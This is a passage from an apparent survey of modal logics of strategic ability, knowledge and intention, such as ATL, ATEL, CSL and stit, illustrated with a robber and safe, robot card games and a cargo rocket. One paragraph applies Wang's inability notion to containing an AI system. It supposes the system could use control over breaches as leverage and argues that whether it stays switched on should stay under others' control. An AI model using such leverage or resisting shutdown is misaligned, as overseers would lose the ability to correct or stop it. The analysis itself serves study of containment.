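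The right-hand side is stit's formula for ability, applied to a coalition and to the next moment. A group's choice cell in stit is the overlap of its members' cells, so it contains exactly the histories still possible once all members have chosen. The operator ◇ corresponds to "there is a joint action", and [A stit] to "whatever the others do".

This translation covers only one step, because a choice cell at one moment does not determine what the coalition will do later. To translate all of ATL, Broersen, Herzig and Troquard used John Horty's strategic version of stit, in which an agent sees to something by following a strategy. They translated ATL's "has a strategy" as the possibility of seeing to the result in this sense.

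The embedding does not work in the opposite direction, because stit can also express what agents are doing. At code 0, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open and ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X jail are both true, because the robber has an action for each result. If he types 0, then [r stit]X open is true on the history that follows and [r stit]X jail is false. ATL cannot express this difference, because its formulas are true or false at a state, and the state is the same whichever digit he is about to type.

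### What a coalition cannot do

In three papers from 2026, Shanxia Wang examines the limits of a coalition's power within Coalition Logic. *A Logic of Inability* defines an inability operator as an abbreviation for ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ, so the operator adds no expressive power. Wang introduces it to make the laws of inability easier to study. For instance, if a coalition cannot ensure φ, neither can any smaller coalition within it, but two coalitions that cannot ensure φ separately may be able to do so together. If all agents together cannot ensure φ, then φ is impossible at the next state.

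A single negated ability does not distinguish France from the coalition of France and Germany in the Treaty of Rome. Neither could ensure the adoption of a proposal, but France and Germany could block one. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, therefore asks both whether a coalition can ensure φ and whether it can ensure ¬φ, which gives four possibilities:

| Status of the coalition | Can it ensure φ? | Can it ensure ¬φ? | Example |
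|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Yes | Yes | France, Germany and Italy, over adoption |
| Positive determination | Yes | No | One of several monitors who can each trigger a shutdown, over whether it happens |
| Adverse determination | No | Yes | France and Germany, over adoption |
| Full inability | No | No | France alone, over adoption |

Full inability is the conjunction of two negated abilities, so it names a distinction that the logic can already express, and satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete. If one coalition has full control over φ, the remaining agents have full inability over it. The converse fails when agents choose simultaneously. For example, the banker and the robber may both have full inability over whether the safe opens.

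An agent with full inability can still matter. France had full inability, but its votes could complete a majority for Germany and Italy. Luxembourg, by contrast, was a "dummy player" on proposals from the Commission, since its vote could never change what a coalition was able to do. All the other members had even numbers of votes, so any coalition of them that fell short of the required 12 had at most 10, and Luxembourg's single vote could not close the gap. On other proposals the treaty also required votes from at least four states, so Luxembourg could be the fourth state that France, Germany and Italy needed.

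Wang suggests full inability as a requirement for containing an AI system. Taking φ to be "there is a breach", this means that the system can ensure neither φ nor its negation, because a system that could ensure that no breach occurs might use this power as leverage. But if containment is perfect and a breach is impossible, every coalition, even the empty one, can ensure that there is no breach. The system then has adverse determination, not full inability, so perfect containment does not meet the requirement. The requirement makes more sense for a variable that should remain under other agents' control, such as whether the system stays switched on.

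*Value Coalition Logic* (Wang 2026) replaces basic facts, which are either true or false, with variables that can have more than two possible values and have exactly one at each state, such as which of three agents holds a resource. Suppose a coalition has two joint actions. The first gives the resource to agent 1 or agent 2, depending on what agents outside the coalition do, and the second gives it to agent 3. The coalition's inability to ensure that agent 1 gets the resource does not distinguish it from a coalition with no influence. The sets of values that its actions leave possible, {1, 2} and {3}, show how much control it has.

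The coalition does not determine, in Ciardelli's sense, who holds the resource, because one of its actions leaves two possible holders. Ordinary Coalition Logic can express the same guarantees with a basic fact for each holder and axioms stating that exactly one of these facts is true. Value Coalition Logic builds those axioms into its models, so a designer does not have to add them.

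## Adding knowledge to strategic ability, from 2002

### What ATEL was meant to express

In ATL, the robber can force the safe open because he sees the code before he types. Describing a robber who cannot see the code requires both ATL's strategies and the indistinguishable states of epistemic logic. In *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003) combined the two in alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL), a first version of which they had presented in 2002. An ATEL model is an ATL model with an indistinguishability relation for each agent. The language adds K_a and the operators for group knowledge to ATL's operators, and each operator keeps its usual truth clause.

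The combined language can express what agents are able to find out or pass on:

- ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_b φ: agent a can ensure that b eventually knows φ.
- K_a φ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_b φ: if a knows φ, a can let b know it.
- D_A φ → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F E_A φ: a group can turn its distributed knowledge of φ into knowledge that every member has.

The third formula expresses a property that a designer may want a system to have, and whether the system has it depends on what the agents can say to each other. Suppose agent 1 knows p and knows that q implies r, while agent 2 knows that p implies q. Neither knows r, but together they have distributed knowledge of it. If 1 announces p, 2 replies that p implies q, and 1 adds that q implies r, then both know r.

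Van der Hoek and Wooldridge also worked through a system with two trains whose tracks share a tunnel and a controller who operates the lights. A train in the tunnel knows that the other is not there, because the controller never admits both. A train outside the tunnel does not know where the other one is. All three agents together can ensure that a given train knows the other is not in the tunnel, by getting the given train into the tunnel. No smaller coalition can, because any agent left out could prevent that train from entering.

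The other use they had in mind was Moore's problem of what an agent must know in order to act. Their first attempt was the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ → K_a ψ, which means that a can achieve φ only if it already knows ψ. They rejected it as too strong, since someone can be able to open a safe eventually without knowing the combination yet. A better version concerns the next step only:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩X φ → K_a ψ

If φ is "the safe is open" and ψ states the combination, the formula means that a can open the safe at the next step only if a knows the combination. This is a sensible requirement, but ATEL's truth clauses don't guarantee it, and it fails in the robber's safe example.

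### Why the robber counts as able

At the state "code 0", ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true in ATEL because typing 0 opens the safe. The robber does not know that the code is 0, but the truth clause for ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ does not require him to know it. ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is true even before the banker has set the code, because ATEL allows the strategy of waiting and then typing the matching digit, which a robber who cannot see the code cannot follow.

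Adding a knowledge operator does not help. K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true at "code 0" if ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true at both states the robber cannot rule out. It is true at both, although a different digit opens the safe in each. So in ATEL the robber can open the safe and knows that he can. Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *Knowing How to Play*, give a simpler case. A blind man is in a room with a lamp and a switch, and he does not know whether the lamp is on. He can flip the switch or leave it alone. In ATEL he knows that he can ensure the lamp will be on.

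Near the end of their discussion, van der Hoek and Wooldridge themselves suggested that an agent's choices should depend on its knowledge, as a reasonable constraint on rational agents. They split this into two conditions. The first is that an agent has the same choices in states it cannot tell apart, and the second is that its strategy picks the same choice in all of them. They matched the first condition with the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ ↔ K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ, where φ begins with a temporal operator, and thought that the second had no counterpart in ATEL.

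Ågotnes later proved that the formula does not match the first condition either. In the safe example, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F code 0 is true at "code 0", because the code is already 0, but false at "code 1", because from there the game leads only to an open safe or to jail. The robber therefore does not know ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F code 0 when it is true, although he can choose from the same two digits in both states.

The second condition is the relevant one for the robber, but in van der Hoek and Wooldridge's models it does not exclude his strategy. In these models, a choice is the set of next states it allows, and actions have no names. Typing 0 at "code 0" and typing 1 at "code 1" both allow only "open", so they count as the same choice, and a strategy that always makes this choice satisfies the condition. Concurrent game structures avoid this because "type 0" is the same action in every state, whatever it leads to.

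### Uniform strategies

The first repair was to allow only strategies an agent can follow. A strategy for an agent a is uniform if it prescribes the same action in any two states that a cannot tell apart. A joint strategy is uniform if each member's part is uniform for that member. The definition makes sense only if a has the same actions available in both states, so models must meet van der Hoek and Wooldridge's first condition. Wojciech Jamroga proposed in 2003 that ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ should refer only to uniform strategies, and most later logics of ability under imperfect information adopted the idea.

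This gives the right answer at the start, where ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is now false. A uniform strategy requires the robber to type the same digit at "code 0" and "code 1", and the banker may set the other digit.

Once the code is 0, however, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true again, because the strategy "type 0 in both states" is uniform and opens the safe from the actual state. At "code 1" the strategy "type 1 in both states" does the same, so K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true as well. Jamroga and Ågotnes point out the odd consequence that the robber has no strategy at the start but is sure to have one if he waits a moment, even though he has learned nothing useful in the meantime.

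Because of this, the law that lets ATL's model-checking algorithm compute an ability one step at a time no longer holds. The robber has a winning uniform strategy in each of the two states that can follow the start, but no single uniform strategy wins from both.

### Four levels of ability

After the banker has set the code, the robber does not know which of his strategies wins. Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004) drew attention to the difference between knowing that one has a suitable strategy (knowledge *de dicto*) and knowing the strategy itself (knowledge *de re*). Moore's condition for ability was de re, since it required one particular action that the agent knew would work. The corresponding condition for strategies requires a single uniform strategy that succeeds from every state the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one.

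Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability on this basis. The table shows which levels the robber has for opening the safe.

| Level | Before the banker sets the code | Code set, robber has not seen it | Code set, robber has learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. He knows a particular uniform strategy that wins (ability de re) | No | No | Yes |
| 2. He knows that some uniform strategy wins (ability de dicto) | No | Yes | Yes |
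| 3. Some uniform strategy wins, whether or not he knows it | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Some pattern of behaviour would win, though perhaps not one he could follow as a strategy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each level implies the ones below it. The second and third levels agree in all three columns, but they differ if the robber suspects that the lock is broken. If the code is 0 and the lock works, typing 0 in every state is a winning uniform strategy. But he cannot rule out a state in which no digit opens the safe, so he does not know that he has a winning strategy of any kind.

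ATEL expresses only the fourth level. If strategies must be uniform, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ expresses the third level and K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ the second, but no formula expresses the first. Jamroga and Ågotnes consider the first level particularly important, but all four useful. For example, a security engineer who wants to be sure that nobody gets into the safe should worry even about a robber with only third-level ability, because the robber may guess right.

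When an agent can tell all states apart, the four levels coincide. In chess both players see the whole board, so a player with a forced win has it de re, even if nobody has found the winning moves. These logics limit ability by what agents can observe but not by what they can work out, for the same reason that epistemic logic makes agents logically omniscient.

### Who has to know the strategy

For a single agent, the first level needs only one new truth clause. Schobbens (2004), in *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall*, studied a version of ATL in which each agent has a given memory. He treated two questions as independent: whether agents have perfect or imperfect information about the current state, and whether they have perfect or imperfect recall of earlier ones. The four combinations give four logics. ATLir is the one with imperfect information (i) and imperfect recall (r),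 in which strategies are memoryless. Its main clause is:

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true at a state s if and only if the coalition A has a uniform joint strategy such that φ is true on every outcome path from every state that at least one member of A cannot distinguish from s.

At "code 0" the robber would need one digit that opens the safe from both "code 0" and "code 1", so ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is false in ATLir, as it should be. If he learns the code, only one state remains possible for him and the formula becomes true.

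In ordinary ATL, memory makes no difference to what a coalition can achieve, but with imperfect information it does. Suppose a driver must turn left at the first junction and right at the second, but the two look the same to him. Under a memoryless uniform strategy he makes the same turn at both and cannot arrive, but he can if he remembers having passed one junction. Schobbens chose limited memory as a realistic compromise, since most models that combine perfect recall with imperfect information make model checking undecidable. Jamroga and van der Hoek add that the strategic and epistemic operators should assume similar powers of memory and observation. Otherwise the driver could know, according to K_a, that he has passed a junction, even though his strategy is not allowed to depend on that memory.

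In ATLir, a coalition knows its strategy only if every member knows that the strategy is winning. Often, though, a boss works out the plan for everyone else, or a team pools what its members know. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a company that can start production alone, start as a subcontractor or wait. The right decision depends on the state of the market, which the company cannot recognise. One consultant can recognise an oligopoly and another can recognise a bad market. In a market that favours small firms, neither consultant alone can identify the right strategy, but if they share what they know, they can identify it for the company to carry out.

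Jamroga and van der Hoek's alternating-time temporal observational logic (ATOL) allows for these cases by adding labels to the ability operator. In the notation of Jamroga and Ågotnes,

⟨⟨A⟩⟩_K(Γ) φ

means that coalition A has a uniform joint strategy that guarantees φ, and that the group Γ can identify it in the sense K. K may be mutual knowledge (E), common knowledge (C) or distributed knowledge (D). The strategy has to work from every state that the chosen group relation links to the actual one. For the company c and its consultants, ⟨⟨c⟩⟩_D(1,2) F success is true in the market for small firms, and ⟨⟨c⟩⟩_E(1,2) F success is false.

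ATOL is very expressive, but it needs a separate ability operator for every combination of acting coalition, advising group and kind of knowledge. Jamroga and Ågotnes call these operators "rather baroque". They wanted to get the same results by putting an ordinary knowledge operator in front of an ordinary ability operator.

### Truth at a set of states

Writing K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ does not achieve this, because K_a checks the states one at a time. By the time the model checker looks for a strategy, it is considering a single state and has lost track of the others. In their Constructive Strategic Logic (CSL), Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore define what it means for a formula to be true at a whole set of states Q:

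- A basic fact is true at Q if it is true at every state in Q.
- ¬φ is true at Q if φ is not true at Q.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true at Q if A has one uniform joint strategy that guarantees φ from every state in Q.
- K_a φ is true at Q if φ is true separately at each state that a cannot distinguish from some state in Q.
- 𝕂_a φ is true at Q if φ is true at the set of all those states taken together.

The new operator 𝕂_a stands for constructive knowledge. The name comes from constructivism in mathematics, which holds that one must produce an object to prove that it exists, and here the object is a strategy. A formula is true at a state s if it is true at the set that contains only s.

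K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true at "code 0" because the robber has a winning strategy at {code 0} and another at {code 1}. 𝕂_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open requires one strategy that wins at {code 0, code 1}. It is false because typing 0 fails at "code 1" and typing 1 fails at "code 0". The first three levels of ability are now 𝕂_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ, K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ.

The two kinds of knowledge can also be combined. Suppose the banker, who knows the code, has a keypad too. Then K_r 𝕂_b⟨⟨b⟩⟩X open is true, because the robber knows that the banker knows how to open the safe. The formula 𝕂_r 𝕂_b⟨⟨b⟩⟩X open instead requires that the robber can identify a strategy which the banker knows to be winning. It is also true, because the banker can tell the two states apart, so "type 0 at code 0 and 1 at code 1" is uniform for him, and it wins from both. The robber can identify this strategy for the banker even though he could not follow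 it himself.

Constructive knowledge can violate the truth principle when it is not about strategies. At "code 0", 𝕂_r ¬code 0 is true. This is because "code 0" is false at one of the two states in the set {code 0, code 1}, so it is not true at the set, which makes its negation true there. The robber therefore constructively "knows" that the code is not 0 when it is 0. Jamroga and Ågotnes restore the truth principle by forbidding negation directly after 𝕂_a. The restricted language is as expressive as the original, because 𝕂_a ¬φ is always equivalent to ¬𝕂_a φ. However, negative introspection and the distribution principle, as usually written, are no longer formulas of the language. Herzig and Troquard had already objected to the non-standard negation in an earlier version of the logic.

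CSL can express everything that ATLir and ATOL can, and more. It can define ordinary knowledge, since K_a φ is equivalent to 𝕂_a⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(φ U φ). The part after 𝕂_a means only that φ is true now, but the "until" returns the evaluation to one state at a time.

### Two robots and three cards

A card game from Jamroga and Ågotnes shows how much the kind of group knowledge matters. Two robots play as a team with an ace, a king and a queen. Each gets one card, which only it can see, and the third card stays in the deck. Robot a may keep its card or exchange it for the one in the deck. At the same time, robot b may keep the ranking (ace beats king, king beats queen, ace beats queen) or change it so that the queen beats the ace. The team wins if a's card then beats b's.

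| a's card | b's card | The team wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Ace | King | a keeps |
| Ace | Queen | a exchanges, or a keeps and b leaves the ranking alone |
| King | Queen | a keeps, or a exchanges and b leaves the ranking alone |
| King | Ace | a exchanges and b changes the ranking |
| Queen | Ace | a keeps and b changes the ranking |
| Queen | King | a exchanges |

For every deal, some pair of actions wins, so in ATEL the robots can guarantee a win even before the cards are dealt, and it is common knowledge that they can. But no uniform strategy wins in every deal. When a holds the queen, it has to keep the card if b holds the ace and exchange it if b holds the king, but it cannot see b's card.

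Now suppose a has the ace and b the queen. Robot a thinks b may have the king, and b thinks a may have the king, so between them they consider three deals possible. The strategy "Robot a keeps, robot b leaves the ranking alone" wins in all three. Each robot knows this, so the team has mutual knowledge of a winning strategy.

The group does not have common knowledge of a winning uniform strategy. If a had the king, it would think that b might have the ace. If b had the ace, it would think that a might have the queen. If a had the queen, it would think that b might have the king. This chain includes both deals in which a has the queen, which require opposite actions from a, so no uniform strategy wins in every deal in the chain.

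There are also stages in between. The robots can agree that a keeps its card only if it is an ace and that b changes the ranking only if it has an ace. This strategy wins in every deal except the one where a has the queen and b the ace, which is three steps along the chain. So everybody knows that everybody knows that the strategy wins, but a third level of "everybody knows" fails. ATOL has no operator for this stage, but CSL can express it as 𝔼𝔼⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩X win, where 𝔼 is the constructive form of "everybody knows".

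If a has the queen and b the king, the team does not even have mutual knowledge of a winning strategy, because a does not know whether to exchange. But b knows that the same strategy wins whether a has the ace or the queen. So b could give the orders, or the robots could find a winning strategy by comparing cards. Whether the team counts as able to win depends on whether the rules let the robots talk, which the model does not specify.

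A group with common knowledge of its winning strategies can fail if it has more than one. In Herzig and Lorini's plant example, the two people have common knowledge that "I water" and "you water" are both winning joint strategies, yet both may water the plant. The clauses of ATLir, ATOL and CSL require that a suitable strategy exists and that the right people can recognise it as winning, but not that they have settled on it.

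### "Possibly knows" and "knows possibly"

Herzig and Troquard thought that stit could deal with the problem more simply. Stit splits ATL's ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ into ◇ and [a stit], so a knowledge operator can be placed between them.

They link pairs of a moment and a history, where ATEL links whole states. Two pairs are linked for a if a cannot tell the moments apart and makes the same type of choice on both histories. For the robber, the history on which he types 0 at "code 0" is linked to the one on which he types 0 at "code 1", but not to either history on which he types 1. The new operator is:

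[a kstit]φ is true at m on h if φ is true at every moment and history linked to them for a.

It means that a knowingly sees to it that φ. Two formulas then express the two kinds of knowledge:

| Formula | Reading | Robber at "code 0", φ = open |
|---|---|---|
| K_a ◇[a stit]X φ | a knows that it can ensure φ | True |
| ◇[a kstit]X φ | a can act so that it knows it is ensuring φ | False |

The first is true because each of the two moments has some history on which the robber's choice opens the safe. The second would be true only if a single digit opened the safe at both moments.

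Reversing the order of the operators in ATEL does not have this effect. At "code 0", ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X K_r open is true because the robber can see that the safe is open once it has opened. The condition should instead be that, after choosing a digit but before seeing the result, he knows that the safe will open.

The new operator can also express ordinary knowledge, with K_a φ defined as □[a kstit]φ, which means that the agent knows φ whatever it chooses. Choosing can therefore add to an agent's knowledge but never reduce it. In Herzig and Troquard's example, Mary knows that the light is on and that she alone controls it, but she does not know whether it will be on at the next moment until she decides what to do.

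Herzig and Troquard use only distributed knowledge for coalitions. Suppose the blind man is joined by a lame man who can see the lamp but cannot reach the switch. Neither knows how to ensure that the lamp is on, but together they do. In another example, two blind men have a switch each, and the lamp is on when the switches are in the same position. Even together, they do not know how to ensure that it is on. Herzig and Troquard argue that common knowledge is irrelevant here because the members of a coalition deliberate together and share what they know. This assumption fits the blind man and the lame man, but not the card-playing robots if the rules forbid them to talk. CSL handles both kinds of team.

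The simple version of their logic covers a single step. They also sketch a version for longer strategies, in which the blind man can touch the bulb to find out whether it is on, then flip the switch if it is off. When he enters, he already knows how to make sure the light is on, although he does not yet know whether he will need to flip the switch. This is like Moore's example, in which a man reads the combination from a slip of paper before he dials it.

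### Herzig's objections

In his 2015 survey, Herzig argued that the problematic properties he had found cast doubt on whether this whole family of logics is suitable for representing and reasoning about knowledge. He detailed several of the objections in an earlier conference talk.

In *Logics for multi-agent systems*, Herzig (2013) finds the problem of the safe in a logic of public announcements as well as in ATL. Suppose you know two facts, and you know that Bob knows one of them and Carol the other, but not who knows which. You want to make a public announcement after which Bob, but not Carol, will know both facts. If Bob knows the first fact, you can say "if the first is true, so is the second". Bob then learns the second fact, while Carol, who already knew it, learns nothing about the first. If Bob knows the second fact, you can say the converse. So you know that a suitable announcement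 exists, but not which one it is. Any logic with an operator for "some action would achieve this" will have this difficulty unless it also specifies what the agent knows about the action.

Herzig's remedy is to name the action in the formula. K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open leaves open which digit the robber types, whereas

K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩_type 0 X open

means that he knows that he can open the safe by typing 0. It is false until he learns the code. Ability de re over one step is then a disjunction, that he knows this of typing 0 or knows it of typing 1. This is Moore's condition again, written out action by action. It is easier to read than truth at sets of states, but a disjunction of single actions does not cover strategies of several steps.

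Herzig's deeper objection is to K_a itself. Like Hintikka, he finds negative introspection too strong, in his case because it rules out an agent who is convinced that it knows something false. These models therefore cannot represent a robber who is sure that the code is 0 when it is 1. Dropping the principle from a logic of ability would require changing the definition of a uniform strategy as well as an axiom. On Hintikka's reading, the relation between states can link a state where the robber has not seen the code to one where he has. A strategy that prescribes the same action in all linked states would then make him act as if he had learned nothing.

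Herzig (2015), in *Knowledge and action*, uses a simpler model, developing an idea of van der Hoek and Wooldridge. A state is a list of which basic facts are true. Each agent controls some of these facts, meaning that it can change them, and observes some of them. An agent cannot distinguish two states if everything it observes is the same in both. In this model the robber controls and observes the digit on the keypad but does not observe the code. If "match" means that the two digits are the same, he knows that he can produce a match, but he cannot set the keypad so that he knows he has produced one. As in stit, these two claims differ in the order of "can" and "knows".

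The simplicity of the basic version limits what it can model. Who observes what is automatically common knowledge, and an agent that knows "p or q" must know p or know q. The muddy children after their father's announcement are a counterexample, since a child who sees no mud would know that it is muddy, but a child who sees some cannot tell from observation alone whether it is muddy too. Herzig therefore adds facts about who observes what other agents observe, and lets announcements eliminate states. These additions let him model the puzzle through to its solution.

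His remaining complaint is about strategies in ATL, with or without knowledge. The formula

⟨⟨i⟩⟩G(married ∧ ⟨⟨i⟩⟩X ¬married)

can be true. It means that i has a strategy for staying married for ever, and that at every moment while following it i is able to be unmarried at the next. The inner ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ considers all of i's strategies afresh, as if i had not adopted one. That is harmless if the question is what i could do, but it leaves no way to reason about what follows from i's having made up its mind.

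The same limit applies to knowledge of strategies. ATLir, ATOL and CSL can express whether an agent can identify a winning strategy of its own, but the states in their models do not record which strategies the agents are using. Huang and van der Meyden (2014) add this information to the states, so their logic can express what an agent would know if it were aware of some of the other agents' strategies. If the robber knew at the start that the banker's strategy was to set the code to 0, he could identify a strategy that opens the safe.

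## Adding intended strategies to ATL, from 2005

The robber can profit from the banker's strategy only if the banker has settled on one, and ATL cannot express that he has. BDI logics have an operator for intention, but what an agent intends need not match any strategy it could follow.

*Intentions and Strategies in Game-Like Scenarios* (Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2005) aimed to join the two traditions. It pointed out that ATL can express who can achieve what, and when, but not how, because strategies appear only in its truth clauses, not in its formulas. Its logic, ATL with intentions, adds names for strategies and a record of what each agent intends.

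### Marking the intended actions

A model of ATL with intentions is a concurrent game structure with an added relation for each agent, which links each state to the actions the agent possibly intends to do there. An agent with a definite plan has one such action at every state. An agent may instead have several, either because it will choose among them at random or because the modeller only partly knows its plans. A modeller who knows nothing about an agent marks all its available actions as possibly intended.

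The logic assumes that agents do only what they intend, so it has no room for accidents or forgetfulness. The clause for ability becomes:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true at a state if and only if A has a joint strategy, made up of actions its members possibly intend, such that φ is true on every path that can result when the other agents also do only what they possibly intend.

A further operator introduces an intention as a supposition. If σ is the name of a strategy,

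(str_a σ)φ is true at a state if and only if φ is true there after we replace a's intended actions, at every state, with those that σ prescribes.

The formula (str_a σ)φ means "suppose that a intends σ; then φ". The strategy "any" allows all of an agent's available actions, so (str_a any) cancels whatever a intended. Putting (str_N any) in front of an ability operator, where N is the set of all agents, gives the operator its ordinary ATL meaning.

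Suppose the banker sets the code at the same moment as the robber types. If every action is possibly intended, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is false. But (str_b set 0)⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true, because the banker's intention excludes the two paths on which he sets 1, and typing 0 opens the safe on the only remaining path where the robber types 0. The banker's intention therefore gives the robber an ability he would otherwise lack. Whether the robber can use this ability depends on whether he knows of the intention, and this logic does not represent such knowledge.

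The formula Int_a σ means that agent a intends to do what σ prescribes at the present state. It is true when the actions that a possibly intends there are exactly the ones σ allows. A group intends a joint strategy when each member intends its own part. This is far weaker than joint intention in Levesque and colleagues' theory of teamwork, since Ann and Ben could satisfy it without either knowing that the other exists.

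Model checking with intentions takes O(m·l) time, as for ATL, where m is the number of transitions and l is the length of the formula. To check (str_a σ)φ, the algorithm replaces a's intended actions and then checks φ. To check an ability, it first computes the states where the goal is true in the full model, then deletes the transitions that require an unintended action and runs ATL's usual algorithm on the trimmed model. The bound stays the same because replacing and trimming each take time proportional to m. Because the goal is evaluated in the full model, an operator (str_a any) inside the goal can make actions that a did not intend available again.

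### An idle agent and a rocket

Jamroga and colleagues illustrate the logic with a rocket that carries cargo between London and Paris. Three agents act at the same time, and each can choose to do nothing.

| Agent | Available actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Load, unload, move the rocket |
| 2 | Unload, move the rocket |
| 3 | Load, refuel |

*A Logic for Strategic Reasoning*, a companion paper also by van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2005), gives the rules in full. Moving takes priority over everything else. If the rocket stays where it is, the cargo goes aboard if more agents load than unload, comes off if more unload, and stays put in a tie. Each flight empties the tank, and the tank can be refuelled only when it is empty. At the start, the rocket and the cargo are in London and the tank is empty.

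In ordinary ATL, agents 1 and 3 can get the cargo to Paris. They both vote to load, outvoting agent 2. Agent 3 then refuels while agent 1 keeps voting to load, in case agent 2 tries to unload. Agent 1 then flies the rocket to Paris and unloads the cargo. Agent 1 cannot do this alone, since agent 3 might never refuel.

Now suppose agent 3 intends to stay idle at every state. On all the remaining paths the tank stays empty and the rocket stays in London, so (str_3 idle)⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G empty is true. Agent 2 can now keep the cargo off the rocket by cancelling agent 1's vote each time, whereas without the supposition agents 1 and 3 could outvote it. Agents 1 and 3 can no longer deliver the cargo, although the rocket works as well as before. In this logic, an agent's abilities are limited to what it can do without going against its own intentions, unless an operator such as (str_3 any) lifts the restriction.

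### Goals as inevitable results

Rao and Georgeff's agents intend that something be the case, whereas a strategy is something an agent intends to do. Jamroga and colleagues connect the two by defining a coalition's goals in terms of its intended strategy. A has the goal φ, where φ describes a path, when

1. φ is inevitable if the members of A do what they intend, whatever the other agents do; and
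2. φ is not inevitable if the members of A may do anything as well.

In symbols, with N∖A for the agents outside A:

Goal_A φ = (str_N∖A any)⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ ∧ ¬(str_N any)⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ

Part 2 excludes logical truths and everything else that would happen anyway, which Rao and Georgeff's agents had to intend. The idle agent 3 does not have the goal that the rocket always be in London or Paris, but it does have the goal that the rocket always be in London. Jamroga and colleagues present this as a correct result.

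This result is correct if agent 3 is on strike against the flight. But the definition depends only on the agent's strategy, so if agent 3 merely wants a nap, it still has the goals of keeping the tank empty, grounding the rocket and keeping the cargo out of Paris, even if it would be glad to see the cargo arrive. The same problem arises with the dentist's patient. If every filling in the model hurts, her plan to have one makes pain inevitable, and she could have avoided the pain by staying at home, so pain counts as one of her goals. Jamroga and colleagues call the definition "somewhat preliminary" because it does not fully deal with unwelcome but inevitable consequences.

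It also leaves out goals that agents clearly have. Suppose agent 1 loads, flies and unloads at every opportunity because it wants the cargo in Paris. Agent 3 may never refuel, so delivery is not inevitable and does not count as agent 1's goal. Under Bratman's asymmetry thesis, an agent can intend something without being sure of success, but here only guaranteed results can be goals.

Both faults arise because the definition is in effect deliberative stit, extended from one step to many. It therefore describes what a plan brings about, and "goal" is a misleading name. An engineer could still use it to find everything that agent 3's idleness will cause.

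### When no one gains by changing plans

Names for strategies also make it possible to ask whether a set of intentions is reasonable. Game theory's best-known standard is the Nash equilibrium, a joint strategy from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. To express it, Jamroga and colleagues borrow a device from the logician Alexandru Baltag and add basic facts of the form u_a ≥ v, meaning that agent a's payoff is at least v. Let σ be a joint strategy, σ_a agent a's part in it, σ_−a everyone else's part, and U the finite set of possible payoffs. Then σ_a is a best response to the others when this formula is true:

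(str_−a σ_−a) ⋀_{v∈U} (⟨⟨a⟩⟩F(u_a ≥ v) → (str_a σ_a)⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F(u_a ≥ v))

The formula means that if the other agents intend their parts of σ, then following σ_a gives agent a at least as high a payoff as it could guarantee with any other strategy. The joint strategy σ is a Nash equilibrium when the formula is true for every agent.

The prisoner's dilemma is a quick check. The payoffs below come from van der Hoek and colleagues. They are years in prison, written as negative numbers, with player 1's payoff first.

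| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −2, −2 | −5, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −5 | −4, −4 |

If player 2 intends to defect, the best payoff player 1 can guarantee is −4, by also defecting. The same is true with the roles reversed, so mutual defection is an equilibrium. If player 2 intends to cooperate, player 1 can guarantee 0 by defecting but gets only −2 by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

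For finite games with a definite end, Jamroga and colleagues prove that their formula agrees with the usual definition of Nash equilibrium. Many interactions between agents have no end, and for these other temporal operators can replace F. With G, for instance, the formula compares the payoffs an agent can maintain forever.

### Can an agent go back on its strategy?

Herzig's marriage example showed that ATL lets an agent abandon a strategy it is supposed to be following. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, had noticed the same thing in a system with a shared resource. Let p mean that agent a has the resource. At state q1, the agent does not have the resource and can either wait, which changes nothing, or grab it. Grabbing it leads to q2, where p is true. The system then moves to q3, where the agent has permanently lost the resource.

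A designer might want agent a to be able to get the resource whenever a needs it, and write this as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p. In ATL the formula is true at q1 because a can wait for ever and always remain able to grab the resource, but a keeps this ability only if it never grabs the resource.

In Ågotnes and colleagues' logic IATL, a strategy stays in force once an agent has chosen it. The operator ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ fixes a's actions for the rest of the formula, so a cannot choose again at the inner ⟨⟨a⟩⟩. The designer's formula is now false at q1. If a commits to waiting, it cannot have the resource next. If it commits to grabbing, it has the resource at q2 but cannot have it at the following state.

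Memory also matters when strategies are irrevocable, unlike in ordinary ATL. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is true at q1 if a can plan to wait once and then grab. A memoryless strategy does not allow this plan, because it assigns the same action both times a is at q1.

Van der Hoek and colleagues' counterfactual ATL (CATL) keeps ATL's ability operator and adds an operator for commitment. C_a(σ, φ) means that φ would be true if agent a committed to strategy σ. We evaluate it by deleting every transition on which a departs from σ. Like supposed intentions, such commitments can help other agents. Agents 2 and 3 cannot ensure that the cargo reaches Paris, because agent 1 can cancel agent 3's vote to load, but they can if agent 1 commits to staying idle.

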